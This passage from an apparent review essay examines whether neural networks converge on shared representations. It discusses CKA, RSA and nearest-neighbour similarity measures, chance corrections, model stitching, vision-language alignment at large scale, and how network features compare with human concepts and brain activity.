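CKA = Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*) *K*_B(*i*, *j*) / √[Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *K*_B(*i*, *j*)²]

where each sum covers all pairs, including each item paired with itself. CKA is 1 if one network's table of inner products is a multiple of the other's.

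Suppose each representation is a single number. Network A puts a wolf at 0, a dog at 1, a cup at 6 and a mug at 8. Network B puts the dog at 0, the wolf at 10, the mug at 60 and the cup at 80. Both group the animals together and the vessels together, but the order within each group is reversed, so the animal nearest the vessels is the dog in A and the wolf in B.

| Measure | Score for A and B | What it ignores |
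|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 1.00 | Everything except which item is nearest to which |
| CKA | 0.79 | Rotation and overall scale |
| RSA | 0.43 | Rotation, overall scale, and any stretching that keeps the distances in order |

B's numbers are ten times as large as A's, but this affects none of the scores. Rotating a representation also leaves all three measures unchanged, which is reasonable because rotation preserves every distance. The measures differ in how they treat uneven stretching. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that two networks can have all their distances in the same order and still have a CKA close to zero.

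### Why large networks score too high

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić examined the scores these measures give to unrelated representations. The scores should be about zero, but CKA's often aren't, and the error grows with the *width* of the networks, the number of entries in each representation.

If we fill 1,024 very long lists with random numbers, the table of their inner products has large numbers along the diagonal, where each list is paired with itself, and small ones elsewhere. A second, unrelated set of long random lists produces the same kind of table. Two networks with representations like these therefore have a high CKA, even though the representations have in common only that each item resembles itself.

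Gröger and colleagues show that this chance score grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width and *n* the number of items. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives its exact average over all ways of pairing one network's items with the other's:

chance CKA = √(*e*_A × *e*_B) / (*n* − 1)

where *e*_A and *e*_B are the networks' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which the items vary appreciably. With 1,024 items, two networks with an effective dimension of 50 get about 0.05 by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 500 get about 0.49.

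CKA can overstate similarity even when two networks do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this in a simple model where two representations share part of their content. If width increases while the number of items stays fixed, CKA approaches 1, however small the shared part is. RSA largely avoids this error. In their simulations, the RSA score for unrelated representations stayed near zero at every width.

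Depth causes a separate error. Each layer has its own representation, and nobody knows beforehand which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs. Doubling the depth of both gives 1,152 pairs, and the highest of 1,152 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288. When Gröger and colleagues built artificial networks out of random numbers, the highest CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

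The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the networks' widths. That is about 0.0098 for *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, the values Huh and colleagues used to compare pictures with captions. Choosing the best pair of layers still raises the chance score somewhat.

The nearest-neighbour score also depends on the number of items, because a larger set contains more items close enough to take each place on the list. *From Plato to Aristotle* compares vision networks with language models on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, with *k* fixed at 10. As the set grew, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, and *Back into Plato's Cave* describes a similar fall. But the chance score fell by a larger proportion, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the networks went from about twice the chance score to about fourteen times. Scores from sets of different sizes therefore can't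 be compared directly.

### The permutation correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring how high the score goes when the items no longer correspond:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the best.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that a photograph of a dog may end up with the caption of a bridge. Apply the same shuffle to every layer, compute all the scores again, and keep the best.
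3. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take as the threshold *t* the value that only the top 5% exceed.
4. Replace the real score *s* with (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or with zero if *s* is below *t*.

Shuffling leaves each network's width, depth and internal distances unchanged. It destroys only the match between a picture and its caption, so the shuffled scores measure how similar the two networks would be without any shared content.

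The correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.45 with a vision network and a threshold of 0.35, while a large one has a CKA of 0.60 with the same network and a threshold of 0.55. The large model has the higher raw score, but the small model has the higher corrected score, 0.15 compared with 0.11.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the picture-and-caption test with 17 vision networks and 12 language models, or 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language models' ability and their similarity to the vision networks. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this correlation should be strongly positive.

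| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA adjusted for items paired with themselves | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance, whether measured by CKA or by nearest neighbours. The tendency of better models to be more similar largely disappeared under CKA, although the remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Under nearest neighbours, the tendency was almost unchanged. The same pattern appeared with videos in place of pictures.

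They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to items that are extremely close together, which makes it sensitive to the exact distances between neighbours. Its scores were near 1 before correction and about zero after. So the networks placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

From these results they proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. It is named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. The claim is weaker than the Platonic one, but it still preserves a good deal about categories. If a dog's neighbours are wolves and other dogs in each network, the networks have much of what they need to form the same small groups. They may still arrange those groups differently, for example in whether animals as a whole are closer to plants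 or to vehicles.

*Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where Brbić works, reports that her team contacted Huh and colleagues before publishing. Brbić called their response "very constructive", which doesn't tell us whether they now accept the narrower hypothesis.

### Does the correction remove too much?

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the correction can hide a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. If one layer of a larger model has a very high effective dimension, the threshold rises for the whole model, even if the model best matches the vision network at a different layer where chance similarity is low.

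The paper tests this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score. The correction lowered the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 in the first LLaMA family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families. This is weak evidence that networks converge on a global arrangement, because two of the families had only three model sizes each, but it is enough to show that the corrected CKA scores do not refute that idea.

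The two papers' results are harder to reconcile for the version of CKA adjusted for self-pairs. Its chance score is already about zero, so the correction should make little difference. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that the trend changed by no more than 0.06 in any family, but Gröger and colleagues found that the trend disappeared. This may be partly because Gröger and colleagues measured the trend across all the language models together instead of within each family.

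The nearest-neighbour trend can also depend on a preprocessing choice that few readers would notice. Huh and colleagues clipped unusually large values in the representations before comparing networks. With clipping, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models shared more neighbours with vision networks (rank correlation with size 0.84). Without clipping, they shared fewer (−0.92). This reversal is from one model family at one depth.

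### Links and distances

CKA depends on how similar all the items in a set are to one another, while the nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are closest to each other. The contrast between their corrected trends could therefore come from either the range of items compared or the use of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by adding a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances.

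Their measure uses a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. One builds it by linking the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through other items, until *n* − 1 links connect all *n* items. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. In the example with the wolf and the mug, both trees link the dog to the wolf and the cup to the mug. To join the two pairs, network A then links dog to cup, while network B links wolf to mug, so the score is 2/3.

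You et al. applied this measure to the same kind of test with 204 pairs of networks. After the permutation correction, every pair shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. Across the pairs, the tree score and the nearest-neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. A link with length *a* in one network and *b* in the other, after rescaling, no longer counts as 1 but as

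exp(−|log *a* − log *b*| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one network counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, as 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and as almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the nearest-neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83%, 35% and 5%.

The formula guarantees this fall unless the lengths match exactly, so You and colleagues also checked whether larger models still agreed more. As τ went from 1 to 0.0001, the average rank correlation between language model size and similarity score fell from 0.74 to 0.29 for the nearest-neighbour score and from 0.65 to 0.13 for the tree score. Requiring equal distances thus weakened the trend at both scales, and the researchers conclude that whether a measure compares links or distances matters more than whether it is local or global.

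The conclusion about distances fits what Gröger and colleagues found, but networks may still agree roughly on the lengths of shared links while failing a test that demands precision. If every shared link differed in length by about 17%, the score would keep 86% of its value at τ = 1, as the nearest-neighbour score did.

The evidence for global convergence is weaker than the tree scores suggest. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so two networks that agree on nearest neighbours must share much of their trees. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. In the example, both links that A and B share join nearest neighbours, and A and B differ on the only link that depends on how the groups are arranged. Among real networks, links that depend on the arrangement of groups matched more often than chance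 in at least 93% of pairs, but it is not established that this matching increases as models grow. The networks probably share some of their larger arrangement, but we have little evidence that they are converging on it.

### The same answers from different representations

None of these scores can show how a network uses its representation. A network might place huskies near wolves and still tell them apart by detecting snow in the background. To find out whether it uses the grouping, an experimenter would have to alter the representation and see whether the network's outputs change.

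Two networks can also give identical answers from very different representations. Suppose a network turns each input into two internal numbers and adds them to get its output. If we double the first number and halve the weight that the last layer gives it, every output stays the same, but the distances between the inputs' internal representations change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the changes of this kind in simple two-layer networks. They could choose weights that arranged the items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed each item correctly in a hierarchy of categories. Two networks can also have the same internal representation and use it to compute different things.

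If the task leaves so much freedom, the agreement between real networks needs further explanation. Braun and colleagues found that having to cope with random disturbances to its own weights forces a network to adopt a particular representation, while having to cope with noisy inputs or perform well on new data does not. Networks may therefore agree partly because training favours solutions that survive disturbances to the weights, which would be an inductive bias of the learner.

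*From Plato to Aristotle* shows directly that the way networks are trained can determine whether they agree. The researchers trained simple networks, starting from different random weights, to compress their input and then reconstruct it. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs they compared at each amount of data agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, even at the largest amount. With a penalty on large weights, agreement on all three became reliable once there was enough data. The task and the source of the data were the same in both cases, so the agreement here depended on the penalty. But when the researchers trained larger networks on 250,000 synthetic images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours without the penalty, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

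Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi used to join halves of two networks, appears to test function directly. The experimenter trains only the connecting layer, called the stitch. When the combined network performs as well as the one that supplied its second half, researchers have often concluded that the two original networks capture similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this conclusion doesn't follow. They trained one network to read handwritten digits in shades of grey, and another to name the colour of plain patches. They then stitched the first part of the colour network to the last part of the digit reader, and trained the stitch on coloured patches, with each colour standing for a digit. The digit reader alone was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colours. The stitch only had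 to learn to map red patches to activations that the digit reader classifies as 0, green patches to those it classifies as 1, and so on.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with random noise in ten clusters, and stitching still worked. Successful stitching therefore shows that one side separates the items into groups and the other has a place for each group, but the groups on the two sides may have nothing else in common. The same doubt applies to the joined networks that Huh and colleagues cite as evidence of convergence, although networks joined on a varied task have to match much more than ten groups.

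Several papers try to repair the method. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that ordinary stitching fails because it doesn't account for what each network ignores. The colour network responds to hue and the digit reader to shape, but the stitch hides this difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines functional similarity relative to a particular task and requires a good stitch in both directions. This is stricter, but it probably wouldn't exclude the colour network if every digit in the test data had its own colour, because each network could then supply the information the other uses.

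Similarity scores and stitching are somewhat related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on the error of a stitched network from the kernel alignment between its two parts. But *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two studies in which scores such as CKA often failed to detect changes that badly damaged a network's performance and responded to changes that didn't affect it. The 2025 paper also suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the stitch itself learns. If the untrained network works nearly as well as the trained one, successful stitching is little evidence of what the trained network has learned.

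## What happens when the sensor changes

A shared sensor cannot explain the agreement that Huh and colleagues measured between vision networks and language models on about a thousand captioned pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke, Alexei Efros and two colleagues looked for neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures. The agreement nearly vanished when they counted only the few closest neighbours, but held steady when they counted a fixed percentage of the set.

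### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

The main comparison was between DINOv2, a vision network that learns from unlabelled photographs, and the language model OpenLLaMA. The researchers kept scoring the original 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, but added more and more other pictures and captions as possible neighbours. The mutual nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1.

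Any two networks might agree less when they have more neighbours to choose from, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on networks that share a sensor. With *k* = 1, a small and a large OpenLLaMA model scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every set size, and a small and a large DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2's agreement with the image half of CLIP was also much steadier than its agreement with any language model. Vision networks and language models differ in their objectives as well as their sensors, but DINOv2 and CLIP have different objectives too, so a difference in objective is probably not enough to explain the collapse.

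The score for pictures and text was also stable when *k* stayed at one hundredth of the set (ten neighbours in a thousand, or 10,000 in a million). Suppose a vision network and a language model both group dogs together, but arrange the dogs within the group in unrelated ways. If 1,000 pictures include eleven dogs, each dog's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten dogs in both networks, and the score for dogs is 1. If a million pictures include 11,000 dogs, each dog's ten nearest neighbours come from 10,999 other dogs, and the score drops to about 0.001. Raising *k* to 10,000 puts most of the dogs on both lists and brings the score back to about 0.91. We should therefore see a stable score at one hundredth of the set and a collapsing score at *k* = 10 if networks share broad categories but order the members differently.

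The real networks follow this pattern at much lower scores. In a small set, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both networks because the set contains few other cars. In a large set, its nearest neighbour in the vision network may be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same make of car, so both neighbours are good but they don't match. Most of the matches that survived in the largest sets were near-duplicates, such as two copies of a picture cropped a few pixels apart.

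This affects the Aristotelian hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which is based on the nearest-neighbour agreement that survived the permutation correction. Among 1,024 items, ten neighbours are the nearest 1%, and Koepke and colleagues argue that agreement at this level is coarse. On a million pictures, the tendency of stronger language models to agree more with vision networks disappeared with *k* = 10 and returned with *k* = 10,000, which is again the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues seem to be right about what the score measures, but they also think that CKA and the nearest-neighbour score reflect the same coarse overlap. If so, it is unclear why the correction weakened the trend so much more in CKA.

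*Back into Plato's Cave* argues that an overlap of 0.008 (about 1%), though still far above chance, shows at most that the networks share part of their structure, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

### Richer captions

Wikipedia's short captions could explain the fall, since Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions raise agreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write a description of around 500 words for each of the million Wikipedia pictures. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the set grew.

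They also used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared the agreement between text and pictures with the agreement between two good vision networks. Longer captions increased the agreement between text and pictures up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then made little difference. At best, text and pictures reached 83–92% of the vision networks' agreement on CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad directions of variation, but only 51–58% on RSA, which takes the whole order of distances into account.

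To find where the text and picture representations disagreed, the researchers reduced each one to its main directions of variation, then gradually added the rest back. The RSA score between text and pictures was 0.75 with three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Two vision networks, or two language models, agreed nearly as well with all the directions as with a few, so the extra directions were not noise. Each kind of network therefore has a consistent fine structure, but that structure differs between vision and language.

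Another of their results fits this account less neatly. Within single ImageNet classes, text and pictures reached 77–85% of the vision networks' agreement. Replacing each class with its average gave a score of 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the vision networks that agreed least. Relative to vision networks, then, text and pictures agreed about as well on the order within a class as on the arrangement of the classes. A long description evidently contains a good deal of information about which photographs in a class look alike, so "coarse but not fine" is a fair summary of the tendency but too strong as a rule.

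Real pictures also have more than one good caption. When Koepke and colleagues went from one to eleven captions per picture, the score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008, while CKA and RSA barely changed. A caption's nearest neighbours had become other captions of the same picture, which could not match the picture's own neighbours. They rightly treat this as a fault in the measure. The same fault may account for some of the fall in the largest sets, where many captions would suit a given picture almost equally well.

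### Stronger language models

Huh and colleagues predicted that as language models improved, they would agree more with vision networks. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the older models' results and tested whether it predicted the newer models' results. For tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. For tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

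The trend returns with cleaner captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision network on several sets of captions. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with vision was 0.26 for short machine-written captions, 0.46 for Wikipedia's, and 0.66 for long, careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model had shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than its length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement, as expected if the agreement comes from knowledge of what things are like.

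Herbst and colleagues also obtained much higher scores than the original 0.16. With good captions, separately trained vision and text networks scored above 0.3, more than the picture and text halves of CLIP, which were trained together. Networks with the same sensor scored about 0.5. But all these tests used 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10, so they restore the trend only at the coarse level.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how language models learn. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun consider details that belong to one sensor alone, such as a photograph's exact viewpoint, which its caption doesn't determine, or the caption's wording, which the photograph doesn't determine. They prove that the share of a representation that encodes such details can't contribute to agreement with another network, however that network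 is built. They then trained a text network to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene, which removes the benefit of encoding their wording. With 109 million parameters, it scored 0.184 for agreement with DINOv2 on the original pairs, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. Changing the objective therefore improved agreement more than a huge increase in size did, so we can't attribute the whole gap between text and pictures to the sensor.

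### Sound, video and solid shapes

The results for pictures largely carry over to other sensors. Koepke and colleagues compared a language model with a video network and with an audio network, using up to 100,000 captioned clips for each. As the set of clips grew, agreement with both networks fell when *k* was fixed and stayed level when *k* was one hundredth of the set. Stronger language models agreed slightly more with the video network but no more with the audio network, perhaps because the audio captions were terse.

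*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Souhail Hadgi and colleagues, 2025) compared text networks with networks that take in three-dimensional shapes. According to Koepke and colleagues' summary, networks trained on shapes alone agreed less well with text unless the researchers carefully chose which part of each representation to compare. Hadgi and colleagues' method uses *canonical correlation analysis*, which searches for directions along which two representations vary together. If it finds some, the networks share structure, but the rest of each representation may be quite different.

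We should expect this if sensors differ in what they can convey, as they did in the toy world of eight objects. Megan Tjandrasuwita and colleagues study this with real data in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025), varying how similar two kinds of data are and how much task-relevant information they share. A picture and its caption share most of it, while in other pairs each sensor contributes something the other lacks. Agreement depended on both the similarity of the data and the amount of shared information.

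Agreement isn't always desirable either. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports experiments that pushed the representations of two kinds of data together during training. When the useful information was mostly in one kind of data, performance could get worse even as the agreement scores rose.

### Matching pictures to words without any pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, ran the matching experiments that Ramidi and Scharp cite. If pictures of dogs are close to pictures of wolves and far from pictures of lorries, the words for them should be similar distances apart. The best matching makes the distances between words most like the distances between pictures. Ten categories can be paired with ten words in 3,628,800 ways, so the perfect matches they found are not luck.

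These results are partly due to selection, because Schnaus and colleagues used a technique for finding sets of categories that are likely to match well, and the best results come from those sets. Koepke and colleagues add that such experiments use small collections with at most a hundred categories and don't scale to ordinary pictures and text. Balestriero and LeCun have since improved the results on a benchmark of this kind. With a hundred categories and no paired examples, their method put the right category among its five best guesses for 64% of photographs, compared with at most 56% for earlier language models and 5% for guessing. The test still only measures whether the method finds the right category.

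### Concepts that depend on a body

We can also use networks trained on text to learn which parts of a human concept survive without human senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four language models the same instructions that psychologists had given people for rating about 4,442 words. Some questions were about emotion or abstract qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others were about the senses or movement, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

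The researchers then tested whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings resembled each other. The table shows the number of kinds of rating for which they found no clear evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory ratings (of 7) | Sensory ratings (of 6) | Movement ratings (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
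| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did reasonably well on emotion and abstract qualities but never reached the human level on the senses or movement. Images seem to help, since GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the ratings that people associate with vision. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

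But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on pictures, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited access to training details. GPT-4 also nearly closed the gap with people on taste, which pictures can hardly explain, since taste has almost no correlation with vision in the human ratings. All four models are old by now, and a model's ratings may not reflect everything it has learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance.

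These ratings also reflect facts about human bodies, such as how much people use their torsos to experience a flower. A learner that gets such a rating wrong may still have a good category of flowers, so its failure is evidence that the feature is specific to humans rather than evidence against natural categories in general.

### Colour without sight

People born blind provide a similar comparison, although they have human bodies and the other human senses. They know a surprising amount about colour. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes a Johns Hopkins study in which blind participants understood, much as sighted ones did, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why. They could also make such inferences about objects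 they had never come across. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, considers it almost certain that this knowledge comes from language.

The limits of blind people's knowledge are just as informative. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reviews a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

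Language therefore conveys broad comparisons better than close ones, much as it does for networks. It can also convey a category without making it important. A blind person may know that strawberries and tomatoes are both red but have no reason to group them together, as pluralists would predict.

### Eyes that evolve with their tasks

These comparisons take the sensor as given, but an animal's senses are shaped by its needs. *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) let simulated agents evolve their own eyes. Each began with one eye containing one light receptor. Between generations, mutations could add or remove eyes and receptors or move the eyes around the body. Every agent learned its task from scratch with the eyes it had, and the most successful agents passed on their eye designs.

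One population had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. It evolved seven eyes spread widely around the body, with four receptors each. Another had to tell food from poison, which differed only in the rotation of a fine pattern. It evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. Both populations started with the same eye and could mutate in the same ways, so the difference came from the tasks.

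This makes it hard to separate the effects of senses and needs by comparing species. Suppose the food-finders formed categories of patterns and the maze-runners did not. The maze-runners might have had no use for the categories, or their eyes might have been too coarse to detect the patterns, but their eyes would be coarse because they had no use for fine ones. An experimenter can separate the two effects by giving the food-finders' eyes to an agent that only has to run mazes. Tiwary and colleagues measured performance and the shape of the eyes rather than categories, so this experiment remains to be done.

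They also found that a bigger network could not make up for a poor visual sensor. This limits the argument that learners will converge as they grow, since extra capacity doesn't supply information the sensor never received.

### Text as a second-hand sensor

Mostly broad categories survive the change from pictures to text, but text is a poor substitute for an independent sensor. A caption begins with light entering a person's eye. The person divides the scene into a dog, a ball and some grass, then writes down the divisions for which the language has words. A language model that learns to group dogs together may have learned about dogs or about how sighted people sort what they see.

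Networks agree on broad kinds such as dogs and cars, which makes this worry more serious. People name these kinds most readily, so they would appear in text whether or not they reflected divisions in the world. Networks also agree about dragons because people write about them. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the related question of how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language, and whether the two can be separated at all.

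Using sound, video or solid shapes doesn't remove the problem, because each was still compared with text. It would be more informative to compare two sensors that don't depend on anyone's description, such as a camera and a sonar pointed at the same objects.

The shared human source weakens the evidence from agreement between the two kinds of network much more than the evidence from disagreement. If sighted people both took the photographs and wrote the text, the networks should be more alike as a result. They still differ in fine order, and the differences would probably be larger if the networks had no human source in common.

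## What happens when the objective or architecture changes

Among vision networks that all take in photographs, changing the training objective usually alters the representations more than changing the architecture does. Some features remain after both changes, and people seem to share many of them.

### Comparisons of many vision networks

Early comparisons measured how well networks match human brains. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), for example, compared nine architectures with the human visual cortex. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), Conwell and colleagues showed in 2024 that very different architectures can match brain activity about equally well, and that the variety of the training images had the most consistent effect.

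Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, ran 64 vision networks on 23 collections of images, including flowers, aircraft and medical scans. For each collection, they used CKA to measure how similar each pair of networks was. They then tested whether the pairs that were most alike on one collection were also most alike on another.

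Suppose networks A and B have a CKA of 0.8 on flower images, A and C have 0.6, and B and C have 0.4. If the scores on medical scans are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, every pair is less alike than on flowers, but the order and spacing of the scores are unchanged, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. If the scores on medical scans are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the order is reversed with the same spacing, so the correlation is −1.

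The average correlation over all pairs of collections was 0.76. It was highest for networks with self-supervised objectives and lowest for comparisons between networks trained on category labels and networks trained on captioned pictures. Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly, and size had less effect than the objective. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network's representation to particular categories, so it generalises badly to pictures that don't contain those categories.

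The sample of networks was unbalanced. For instance, only networks trained with captions had learned from the very largest data sets, so part of the apparent effect of the objective may come from the data. A group of networks can also be highly consistent without being highly similar. The networks trained with captions resembled one another most, while the self-supervised networks were less alike but kept their relative similarities from one collection to the next.

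The same experiment bears on the claim by Huh and colleagues that networks converge as they become more capable. In image collections limited to one subject, such as flowers, no pair of networks was both accurate and dissimilar. On ImageNet, which covers a wide range of subjects, many pairs were. Ciernik and colleagues think varied pictures contain more contextual clues, which would let networks succeed in different ways. For example, a network could identify a boat by the water around it, but the background is less likely to help it tell a tulip from a rose.

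In their controlled comparisons, Mahner and colleagues scored each network by how consistently, on average, its dimensions recurred in the other networks. The last column below gives the estimated share of the variation in that score that the changed factor explains.

| What differed | What stayed roughly the same | Networks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Objective and training photographs | 64 | 7% (not significant) |
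| Visual task | Architecture and training photographs | 23 | 60% |
| Learning from pictures alone, from captions, or from both | Type of architecture and training data | 9 | 38% (not significant) |

They conclude that no single inductive bias accounts for the shared dimensions. That seems right for architecture, although the margin of error allows an effect of up to 29%. But the conclusion understates the role of the objective, because networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the largest number of widely shared dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from pictures had the fewest. The third comparison is too small to rule out a large effect.

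However, the score measures agreement with this particular collection of networks, at least 64 of which were trained to classify the same photographs. The collection therefore contains many more networks similar to one trained to name objects than to one trained to remove noise. The object-naming network's higher score may partly reflect how often engineers train networks for that task.

A network's score was not correlated with its size or its accuracy on ImageNet. This is some evidence against the view that networks converge as they grow, though larger networks could share more nearest neighbours without sharing more of these dimensions.

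### Features that networks share with brains

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested whether the features that networks share with one another are also the ones they share with people. They broke the representations in each layer into separate directions of variation, more than 200,000 in all. For each direction, or dimension, they measured how well they could predict its values from the activity of every other network in the set:

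universality = median(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₘ)

where *r*₁ is the correlation between the real values and those predicted from the first of the *m* other networks. If three other networks give correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the universality is 0.8. Chen and Bonner scored similarity to the brain in much the same way, using scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

Chen and Bonner applied this method to three sets of trained networks. The first had 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the second had 19 with different architectures, and the third had nine with the same architecture but different tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaws. In every set, most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain, but a small group scored very high on both universality and similarity to the brain. The rank correlation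 between these two measures was 0.61 for the different starting weights, 0.65 for the different architectures and 0.68 for the different tasks. The correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32 when they controlled for how much of a network's variation each dimension explained.

Very few dimensions were both similar to the brain and specific to networks with a particular architecture or task. Chen and Bonner also found that keeping only each network's five or ten most universal dimensions did not make it noticeably less similar to the brain. Among the networks with different tasks, the most universal dimensions near the output grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. A LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, calls these results some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

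These results are good evidence that the shared features don't depend on the exact architecture or task. They are weaker evidence about the world, because networks can share features for other reasons. Chen and Bonner found that 20 untrained networks with random weights also had dimensions in common, though these mostly reflected simple properties such as broad changes in brightness and resembled the brain much less. Since these networks had learned nothing, the agreement must have come from the photographs and the wiring. Chen and Bonner also point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share that useless feature.

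Mahner and colleagues used a stricter test than Chen and Bonner. They matched each dimension to a single dimension in another network, whereas Chen and Bonner's main method allows any weighted mixture of the other network's units. No dimension scored above 0.54 out of 1. When people looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, they saw no common theme for 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Yet the least shared dimensions contributed about as much to a network's overall pattern of similarities as the most shared ones. So networks share many features that people can recognise, but those features leave out much of how a network arranges pictures.

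The objective can still affect how well a network matches the brain. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues found that the match changed when they trained networks to predict a language model's representation of an image's caption instead of the image's category label. Labels may not have to be detailed to produce human-like representations, since *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports such representations in models trained on very broad distinctions.

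*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data organised their intermediate layers very differently, even when they predicted brain activity about equally well.

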